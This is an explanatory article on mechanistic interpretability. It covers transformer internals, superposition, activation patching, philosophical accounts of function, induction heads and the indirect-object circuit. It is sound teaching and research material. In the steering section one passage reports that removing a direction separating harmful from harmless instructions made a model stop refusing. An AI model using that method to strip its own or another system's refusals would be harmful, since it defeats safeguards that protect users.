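# Identifying and validating reusable functional components inside neural networks

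## How researchers look inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in these operations, called weights, by automatically adjusting them until the outputs fit the data. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares studying a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, and the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, correspond to its memory. A reverse engineer usually has no variable names and must work out what each part of memory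 represents, and a researcher has much the same problem with several thousand activations.

Some researchers report finding functional components inside neural networks. A functional component is an internal structure that can be identified without relying on its label, does a specified job, and does the same job across different tasks. Researchers disagree about how large such components are and whether the reported ones meet this definition. The most visible dispute is over a 2026 claim that language models have something like a working memory. Following the dispute requires some knowledge of what is inside a language model and how researchers can tell.

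### From text to a prediction

Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a longer text, the software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again.

Inside, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that researchers still study). That vector is the start of the residual stream: the vector kept at each text position, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer, also known as an MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer's work as two additions:

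- *x*′ = *x* + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)
- *x*″ = *x*′ + (output of the MLP, computed from *x*′)

An attention head copies information from some text positions to others. At each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the residual stream. One pair of learned matrices determines which positions the head copies from, and another pair determines what it copies. For example, to predict "Mary" after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model has to move the name from the start of the text to the end, and attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions.

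The MLP consists of neurons and works on each position separately. In the simplest design, each neuron compares the residual stream vector with one fixed vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a second fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that activation.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable. Because every head and neuron contributes by addition, the final logits are a sum of separate contributions, apart from some rescaling. Researchers can therefore measure how much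 a single head added to the score for "Mary", which they could not do so directly in many other kinds of network.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A network's design defines its heads and neurons, but these may not be the right units for understanding its behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed describing networks in terms of features and circuits, based on their study of an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, that represents one recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a window feature at the top of an image patch with a wheel feature at the bottom. Besides examining images that activated the network's curve detectors,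 Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

The weakness of this definition is that "recognisable property" ties features to what humans happen to recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three alternatives in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were satisfied with none. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include an arbitrary mixture of cat and car. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

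Many neurons represent more than one property. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, called polysemantic, quickly make circuits hard to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them covers 25 possible relations, which researchers cannot examine one at a time.

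The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

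Rarity matters because features that are present together can interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is 0.31, even though neither neighbour is present. The readings along the two far directions are −0.81. A nonlinear function can cut off the negative readings and, with a threshold, the small positive ones too. But when two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The scheme works as long as such collisions are rare. Only *n* directions can be exactly at right angles in *n* dimensions, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so adding dimensions makes room for many more features.

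When a network's features are in superposition, researchers can't identify them all by listing its neurons. They have to search for the directions that represent them, and for several years they did this mainly by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate those directions.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped produce the original evidence, withdrew it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, that its late layers were messy for ordinary architectural reasons, and that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they stand. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, with small related offshoots. The figure depends on what counts as "one thing".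 Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

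The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things. Two features in two dimensions can sit diagonally to the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, and this case matters more for language models. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, all writing into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single job, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another. Readable neurons would greatly help anyone studying MLPs, but they would not by themselves make the residual stream easy to read.

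### The instruments

A probe is a simple classifier trained to test whether a network's activations carry information about some property. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs the model on positive and negative sentences, saves the activations at one layer, trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart, and tests it on sentences left out of the training. A linear probe learns a direction and scores a new activation by how far it points that way. Some of the accuracy may come from the classifier's own learning, so careful researchers also train a second probe on scrambled labels and compare the two. Even if the first probe is much more accurate, the network itself may never use the information.

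Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part. The researcher removes the part's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value, and measures how much worse the network performs. Choosing a neutral value is difficult. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. If an attention head's output usually stays near some large constant, the later layers depend on that constant, and setting it to zero can disrupt them regardless of what the head does. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over many texts, which keeps the constant and removes whatever varied with the input. Resampled ablation substitutes the part's output on another text, so the later layers receive a value that the network actually produces.

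All three methods also fail to show why a component matters. Suppose that ablating a head stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The head might matter because it carries the landmark, or because it registers that the text is English, or that a place name should follow. Activation patching distinguishes these possibilities by replacing an activation in one run with the matching activation from a run on another text, to see how the output changes. The choice of the second text determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give variations on this prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that store the language. Patching does not detect parts that handle only what the two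 texts have in common, however important those parts are.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which runs the model three times. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the model's activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one part of the model, such as an attention head, with its saved value from the clean run. The researcher measures the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

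Suppose that the clean run gives a logit difference of 3, so that the model strongly favours Paris, and the corrupted run gives −1, a mild preference for Rome. With the one head patched, the difference is 2. The patch has moved the output by 2 − (−1) = 3, and the whole distance between the corrupted and the clean run is 3 − (−1) = 4:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

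So putting this one head's output into a run about the Colosseum restores three quarters of the preference for Paris. The researcher repeats this for every head and maps the scores. The scores don't have to add up to 100%, because a late head's saved output already includes the effects of earlier parts in the clean run.

The result depends on the measure. The probability of Paris against Rome is 95%, 27% and 88% in the same three runs, so by this measure the same patch seems to restore about 90% of the behaviour. Probabilities flatten out near certainty, so raising the logit difference from 2 to 3 adds only 7 percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most for this reason, and because contributions to the residual stream add up in logits.

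Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising, tests whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, to test whether the behaviour survives without the part's proper output. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. In it, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

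Patching a part changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which later parts passed the effect on. Path patching applies the replacement along only one connection, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver, and leaves the sender's other connections as they were. If head A affects the output only through head B, patching the direct path from A to the output doesn't change the output. If A acts on the output directly and B merely boosts the signal, patching the direct path does change it. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Researchers can therefore use path patching to work out how the important parts connect to form a circuit.

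Steering tests a direction instead of a part. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs and checks whether this produces the behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues report cases where subtracting a sentiment direction was enough to reverse the sentiment of the generated text. They also describe an experiment in which researchers took the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, then removed that direction from the output of every part, and the model stopped refusing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron is a kind of steering vector, since it adds one fixed vector to the stream whenever the context activates it.

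Each of these instruments can mislead, some of them badly, when one reads more into a result than the experiment tested.

### Why look for parts at all

A large model has far too many weights for anyone to explain each of its behaviours from scratch. Researchers hope that the same structures recur, so that once they understand a structure they can recognise it wherever it is used again. Olah and colleagues called recurring patterns in the circuits they studied "motifs", a term borrowed from biology, and suspected that motifs might eventually matter more than any single circuit. They also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They showed curve detectors in four image networks, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but called this evidence anecdotal. If the pattern held in general, researchers might be able to build something like a periodic table of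 visual features. Otherwise, they would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

A structure is reused when it does the same job in more than one task within a single network. Finding it in several networks does not show this, nor does finding a head active in two tasks, since the head can do unrelated things in each. Reuse would save researchers the most work. A head that carries names to the end of a sentence about milk might also do so in a legal contract, and a researcher who understood it in the first setting would already have part of the explanation for the second.

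## What separates a functional component from an analogy to an organ

Interpretability researchers often borrow anatomical terms for structures that a network might reuse. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) wrote that most work on circuits had studied "tiny little veins", meaning individual neurons and the connections between them. Anatomists give more attention to larger structures such as the heart or the respiratory system, and Voss and colleagues wondered whether neural networks have any equivalent. They had one candidate, the grouping of related neurons into separate branches of image networks. They hesitated to claim explicit parallels with the brain because none of them was a neuroscience expert. Olah (2023) quoted their comparison with anatomy in *Interpretability Dreams* when setting out long-term hopes for the field.

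### What the comparison claims

Calling a structure an organ implies that it has several properties. A heart has a boundary, so an anatomist can cut it out without knowing what it is for. It has a function, pumping blood, that many activities depend on, including running and digestion. It also recurs in every vertebrate. A structure in a neural network could have some of these properties without the others.

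Designers divide a network into layers, heads and neurons before training, but the functions it learns need not follow these boundaries. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) used small artificial networks to test whether dividing a network into modules guarantees that each module specialises, and found that in general it does not. A function can also lack a boundary if the network spreads it over directions that overlap with those of other functions.

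Use in many tasks is weaker evidence of a functional component than it sounds. A transformer computes every head and neuron at every position of every text, so almost any part will show some activity during almost any task.

Vertebrates have hearts because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Two networks that start from different random weights have inherited nothing from each other, so if the same structure forms in both, it is probably because similar data and tasks favour it, much as flight favoured wings in both birds and bats. Voss and colleagues saw some specialisations recur across architectures and datasets, but a functional component could exist in only one model.

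### Why researchers keep the comparison anyway

The best argument for comparing components to organs is scale. A large language model has millions of neurons, and a complete list of its small circuits might be about as readable as a cell-by-cell description of breathing. Olah points out that programmers can reduce any program to machine instructions but don't work at that level, and he hopes for similar abstractions built on top of features and circuits.

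Some facts may also be visible only at a higher level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of flocking birds, which steer towards the average heading of their neighbours. Nobody could discover that rule by studying one bird. The paper also notes that biologists mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

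Analogies can also suggest experiments. The neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, commenting on the work of Voss and colleagues, proposed disabling units in artificial networks that correspond to the neurons damaged in early Alzheimer's disease, to study what goes wrong and what might restore the lost ability.

Most of Olah's examples of larger structures come from image networks. Olah expected language models to contain similar ones and thought superposition was hiding them. If Cammarata's more recent argument about readable neurons is right, superposition is a weaker explanation than it was in 2023, and researchers should be finding these structures more easily. Either way, the analogy gives researchers a reason to look for such structures, but showing that they have found one requires an account of what it means for a part to have a function.

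### Function as a role in an explanation

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most people would say only the pumping is its function, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about why.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties functions to explanations of what a larger system can do. A part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *S*, relative to an analysis *A* of how *S* does *G*, when:

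- *x* can do *F* in *S*, and
- *A* adequately explains how *S* does *G*, partly by citing the fact that *x* can do *F*.

A worker's function on an assembly line is whatever the worker does that helps explain how the line turns out the product. The worker may also whistle, but whistling isn't part of that function because it doesn't help explain how the product gets made. Similarly, a circuit analysis might explain how a language model completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary" partly by showing that an attention head copies a name to the final position. The head then has the function of copying names, relative to that analysis.

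This account suits networks because it doesn't depend on where a part came from or require the part to be necessary. In Cummins's example, the left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood even though a healthy right kidney could do this alone. Similarly, an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the ablated head had no function, since another head may have performed that function instead.

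An objection to Cummins's account is that it counts too many effects as functions. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds make up the body's circulatory noise, so the heart would have the function of throbbing audibly. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the parts' organisation explains more. The noise analysis is worth little because it explains a sound by adding up sounds. This is a matter of degree, which Cummins concedes may disappoint philosophers.

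The same standard separates good circuit analyses from poor ones. Reporting that fifty heads each add a little to the logit of "Mary" does little more than divide the effect into smaller effects of the same kind. It would be more informative to report that one part finds the names, another rules out John and a third copies the remaining name.

Cummins's functions also depend on which conditions the analyst chooses. Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, points out that a washing machine might wash clothes well while switched off if the floor shook in just the right way. Nothing in the machine itself determines whether that counts as part of how it works, so the analyst has to specify which inputs and surroundings the analysis covers. For a neural network, the claim "head 5 copies names" is incomplete until someone specifies in what kinds of text.

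### Function as the reason a part exists

The main alternative defines function by history. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of *X* is *Z* when *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* results from *X* being there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they thump, so pumping is their function. Millikan's version, the theory of proper functions, requires a lineage of copied items that survived because their ancestors had some effect that actual competitors lacked.

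Unlike Cummins's account, this one allows for malfunction. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing, since hearing is why earlier ears survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), Cummins explicitly rejects the demand for an account of malfunction. On his view, a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood to sustain life lacks that function.

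It is unclear whether training gives the parts of a network functions in the historical sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that it does, because training is a form of artificial selection and the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights in a single set at once, in whatever direction lowers the loss, rather than copying successful variants and discarding the others. There is no lineage of copies, so Millikan's definition doesn't obviously apply.

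Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of copying. He argues that a synapse can acquire a function by persisting where its rivals did not, even though synapses don't reproduce. This fits training better, since useful structures tend to survive further updates while useless ones get overwritten. However, Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines a population as individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing, and it isn't obvious that the structures in a network form one. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues give some reason to think they might, since limited room forced those networks to drop some features to represent others.

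In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also find it clearer that models undergo something like learning than that they undergo the relevant kind of selection. They note that, according to some prominent theories of how internal states get their meaning, learning alone provides the required history.

Even if training selects, "it reduces the loss" would be a poor description of any one part's function, because it applies to every useful part. Millikan holds that most biological traits have a series of functions, each bringing about the next, and that none of them deserves to be called *the* function. A head might copy a name, which raises the score of "Mary", which in turn reduces the loss, and only the start of that series distinguishes it from other heads.

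Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. Similarly, a structure that forms while a model learns to predict web pages might take on another role when developers later train the model to hold conversations.

The difference between the two accounts matters when researchers say what a part is "for". Patching and ablation measure what a part does now, so on their own they support claims of Cummins's kind. Showing that the part exists *because* it does this requires evidence from training, for example that the structure grew while this effect was lowering the loss. Cummins describes a stone that fell by chance onto an old mosaic and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries, although that isn't why it is there. Some structures in a network could be similar accidents,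 left over from the random starting weights and later put to use. Researchers who have saved copies of a model from different stages of its training are much better placed to check this than palaeontologists, who usually cannot recover the selection pressures on extinct animals.

### Whether a part belongs to the mechanism

Cummins's account doesn't include a method for deciding which parts belong in the explanation. In 2007, Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience who drew on Cummins's work, proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, changing the component changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the component.

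Whether a component is part of the mechanism for a behaviour depends on both its effect on the behaviour and the behaviour's effect on it. People cannot read if their hearts stop, but the heart is not part of the mechanism for reading, and giving someone a page to read barely changes their heartbeat. Conversely, a neuron might respond to every name in a text yet make no difference to the output. Patching tests the component's effect on the behaviour, and changing the prompt tests the behaviour's effect on the component.

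Critics object that the test confuses causes with parts. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, but a component is not distinct from the mechanism it helps make up, so an experimenter cannot manipulate one as a cause of the other. Craver and colleagues revised the account in response to this objection in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revision succeeds only by giving up what was distinctive about the original, since belonging to a mechanism now amounts to lying on the causal path between its input and its output. That may be a loss for the philosophy of mechanisms, but it matters very little for interpretability, because a network has a definite input and output, and activation patching measures something close to whether a part carries an effect from one to the other.

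Mutual manipulability is still too loose a criterion. The initial token vectors change with every prompt, and destroying them ruins every answer, but nobody would call them the arithmetic component.

### One region, many uses

The organ comparison can also mislead people about the brain. Michael Anderson's *Neural Reuse* (2010) reviews brain-imaging studies and argues that a typical region of the cortex contributes to tasks in many domains. Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, is also active in tasks that involve movement. Anderson attributes this to evolution and development putting existing circuits to new uses, often without ending the old ones. On his account, different tasks use many of the same regions in different combinations.

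Anderson distinguishes a brain region's working (the operation it performs locally) from its uses (the larger tasks it serves). A region is reused in the sense that matters for functional components if its working stays the same while its uses vary. It would be a mistake to name such a region after the task in which someone first noticed it. Brain imaging can't confirm that the working stays the same, because it shows only that a region is active.

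### Conditions for a component claim

Together these arguments suggest six conditions that a claim to have found a functional component should meet.

1. Researchers can identify the structure without relying on its label. If "the memory module" just means whatever is most active during memory tasks, no experiment could show that a model lacks one. A layer and head number will do, as will a fixed procedure for computing a direction. Searching for a structure by its supposed job is risky. Olah notes that a probe for dog heads can succeed in a layer that has no dog-head detector yet, because the snouts, fur and eyes detected there already predict a dog head.
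2. The claim states what the structure takes in and what it puts out, and for what range of inputs. He and colleagues describe a cash register at several levels: it does addition, it does so by adding digits and carrying, and some physical device carries out those steps. "Memory", like "addition", describes an ability of the whole system. The job of a component is one of the steps.
3. The structure is causally involved, in both of Craver's directions. Because of cases like the kidney, the behaviour need not fail completely without it.
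4. Disturbing the structure leaves behaviour that doesn't need its job largely intact.
5. The structure does the same job in more than one task.
6. The claim predicts something that could turn out false, preferably in a case that played no part in forming the claim. Olah and colleagues suggest one such test: anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

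Specificity and reuse are in some tension. If many tasks use a component, ablating it will harm many tasks, which can look like general damage. The only way to tell the difference is to state the component's function precisely enough to predict which tasks will suffer and which won't. A vague description of the function therefore weakens several of the other conditions.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher gives a model prompts such as "The recipe needs flour, eggs, milk and sugar. The third item is", and finds that head 6 in layer 14 seems to supply the answer. She then claims that the model has an organ for tracking the order of items in a list.

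The head's position in the network identifies it, regardless of its name. Its job is also fairly clear. Given a list and a word such as "third", it copies the item at that place to the end of the text. Three results so far appear to support the claim. When the researcher patches the head's output from a prompt asking for the second item into one asking for the third, the model answers "eggs", the second item, in 85 of 100 cases. When she changes the number word in the prompt, the head copies a different item. Ablating the head lowers accuracy on list questions from 96% to 41%, while accuracy on arithmetic and translation falls by less than one percentage point each.

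She then tries questions about which of two historical events happened first. Ablation lowers accuracy here too, from 90% to 70%, which she takes as evidence of reuse. But when she patches in the head's output from a question whose correct answer is the other event, the model's answer doesn't change. On closer study, she finds that in these prompts the head mainly signals that the answer should be one of the two events named. The head therefore contributes to both tasks but performs a different function in each. The evidence for specificity also looks weaker now, because arithmetic and translation happen to need neither function.

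If an attention head is an organ for tracking the order of events, it should also handle a story told out of sequence. A researcher writes a story in which Ana washes the dishes after eating a meal that she had cooked earlier, and asks what Ana did first. The head copies "washed", the first activity mentioned, instead of "cooked". This result contradicts the claim that the head tracks order in general.

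The narrower claim that the head copies the *n*th item of an explicit list still holds. The head might still be a functional component if it also picks out the third argument of a function in computer code or the third party named in a contract. The six conditions don't determine whether those are different tasks from the recipe or the same task with different words. Dividing tasks more finely makes it easier to report reuse, so researchers should decide what counts as a separate task before running the experiment.

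## The view that components are small circuits used in many tasks

According to the most detailed account of functional components, a network learns a limited set of small mechanisms, each made of a few attention heads, and combines them differently for different tasks. One argument for this is that a model must learn to predict contracts, recipes and computer code with the same weights. Training on any of these texts can strengthen a mechanism that helps with all three, whereas a mechanism that helps only with recipes improves only during training on recipes. Reuse would also explain how models can continue patterns that never occurred in their training data, since they could apply mechanisms learned from other patterns.

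Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) that if a model handled each task differently, a complete set of circuits would be no more useful than the model itself. The view that components are reused therefore needs evidence that understanding a mechanism in one task helps researchers understand another task.

### Induction heads

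The best-known candidate continues sequences that have already occurred. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. An induction head makes "D", the first token of "Dursley", more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this together:

1. At the first "D", a previous-token head copies information from the position before it. The vector at "D" now includes the fact that the preceding token was "Mrs".
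2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with the preceding token recorded at each earlier position. "D" is the best match, so the head gives that position a large weight.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "D".

The comparison in step 2 uses the standard attention mechanism. Every head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can copy from. A position gets more weight when its key has a larger dot product with the query. In an induction head, the query represents the current token, and each key represents the token just before that key's position.

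This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it works on meaningless text. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running a model on a string of random tokens that occurs twice and checking for steps 2 and 3. This test shows what a head does but not how it does it. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head moves one place forward from there.

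Olsson and colleagues investigated how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, and measured it as how much lower the loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models, in which no head can use another head's output, showed neither change.

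Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps this is when models learn to pass information between layers at all, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To test the connection more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position *j* with the key at the position before:

*k*′ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

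Training sets α separately for each head, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. This change performs step 1, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without it.

The strongest evidence comes from small models with attention layers but no MLPs, where ablating the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as medium and correlational.

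Olsson and colleagues found suggestive cases of reuse in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that passed the random-token test also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should come next, even where the languages order their words differently. In an invented labelling task, where a month followed by an animal was labelled 0 and a colour followed by a fruit was labelled 3, another head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Both behaviours resemble induction with a looser definition of a match. But the examples are hand-picked, and the researchers could not work out the mechanism in a model of that size.

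*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) again finds that the ability to repeat earlier text appears abruptly, and sooner in larger models. The wider claim about in-context learning has needed revision, because the term also covers few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot learning mainly to function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models, removing function-vector heads hurt performance more on 19 few-shot tasks, while removing induction heads hurt it more on the token-loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. There also seems to be more than one kind of induction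 head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

An induction head and its partner head form a very small circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a complete behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the task, called indirect object identification, the model must complete a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

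Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back through the network. For comparison they used sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. On the sentence about Mary and John, the classes work as follows:

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
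- Induction heads, at the second "John", attend to "went". Their output indicates that "John" is a repeat and where it occurred before.
- Duplicate-token heads provide the same information by attending directly from the second "John" to the first.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information from the second "John" to the final word, "to". There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they give less weight to "John".
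- Name-mover heads, at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".
- Negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.
- Backup name-mover heads start copying the name if researchers ablate the regular name movers.

The induction heads are the most relevant to reuse. They attend to the word after the earlier "John", as they would in repeated text, but predicting "went" would be useless here. Later heads use the output mainly as a pointer to a position. In Anderson's terms, at least the matching step of these heads' working stays the same while their use changes. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the heads produce the pointer, so it is uncertain how much of what they do in repeated text carries over.

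The circuit does well on some tests and badly on others. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit still achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit also led them to predict, correctly, that repeating Mary's name as well would confuse a model that finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the model made errors only 0.4% of the time, so the longer text did not cause the increase.

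If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should affect both in the same way. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that failed this test, and found some for which the circuit's and the model's logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart. The intact model's logit difference was 3.56. Evidently the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The analysis also covers only attention heads, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model fail.

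Later studies have mostly narrowed the claim. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits fall into groups by prompt format. In GPT-2, the order in which the sentence names the two people matters a great deal. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this task among others and found that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another. The circuit may also differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) applied one search procedure to three models with about a billion parameters each and did not get the same circuit from them. Wang and colleagues described well how one model handles sentences built from 15 templates, but "the indirect-object circuit" may be too general a name for what they found.

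### The same heads in a second task

Merullo and colleagues asked whether a model uses this circuit for anything else. They compared the name task with one called Colored Objects. A typical prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. A solved example earlier in the prompt shows the model the format. The two tasks have little in common linguistically, but both require the model to select one of several candidates from the text and copy it.

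GPT-2 small performed poorly on Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used the larger GPT-2 Medium. They first repeated the analysis of the name task and found essentially the same circuit, with one improvement. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, but the corresponding head in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name, so it lowers the score of the wrong answer.

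They then used path patching on Colored Objects, comparing prompts that differ only in which object the question is about. Working back from the logits, they found that mover heads copy a colour to the output, and that most of these are the same heads that copy names. The mover heads depend on three heads they call content gatherers, which bring information about the object being asked about to the end of the prompt. When the researchers blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by choosing among the three colours at random. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%. The content gatherers in turn depend on induction and duplicate-token heads, which detect that "pencil" has occurred before. These heads are also largely the same as in the name task.

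In both tasks, the model detects a repetition and uses it to decide what to copy. The repeated word in the name task is the wrong answer, and inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from it. In Colored Objects, the repeated word names the object whose colour is the answer, and content gatherers steer the mover heads towards that colour.

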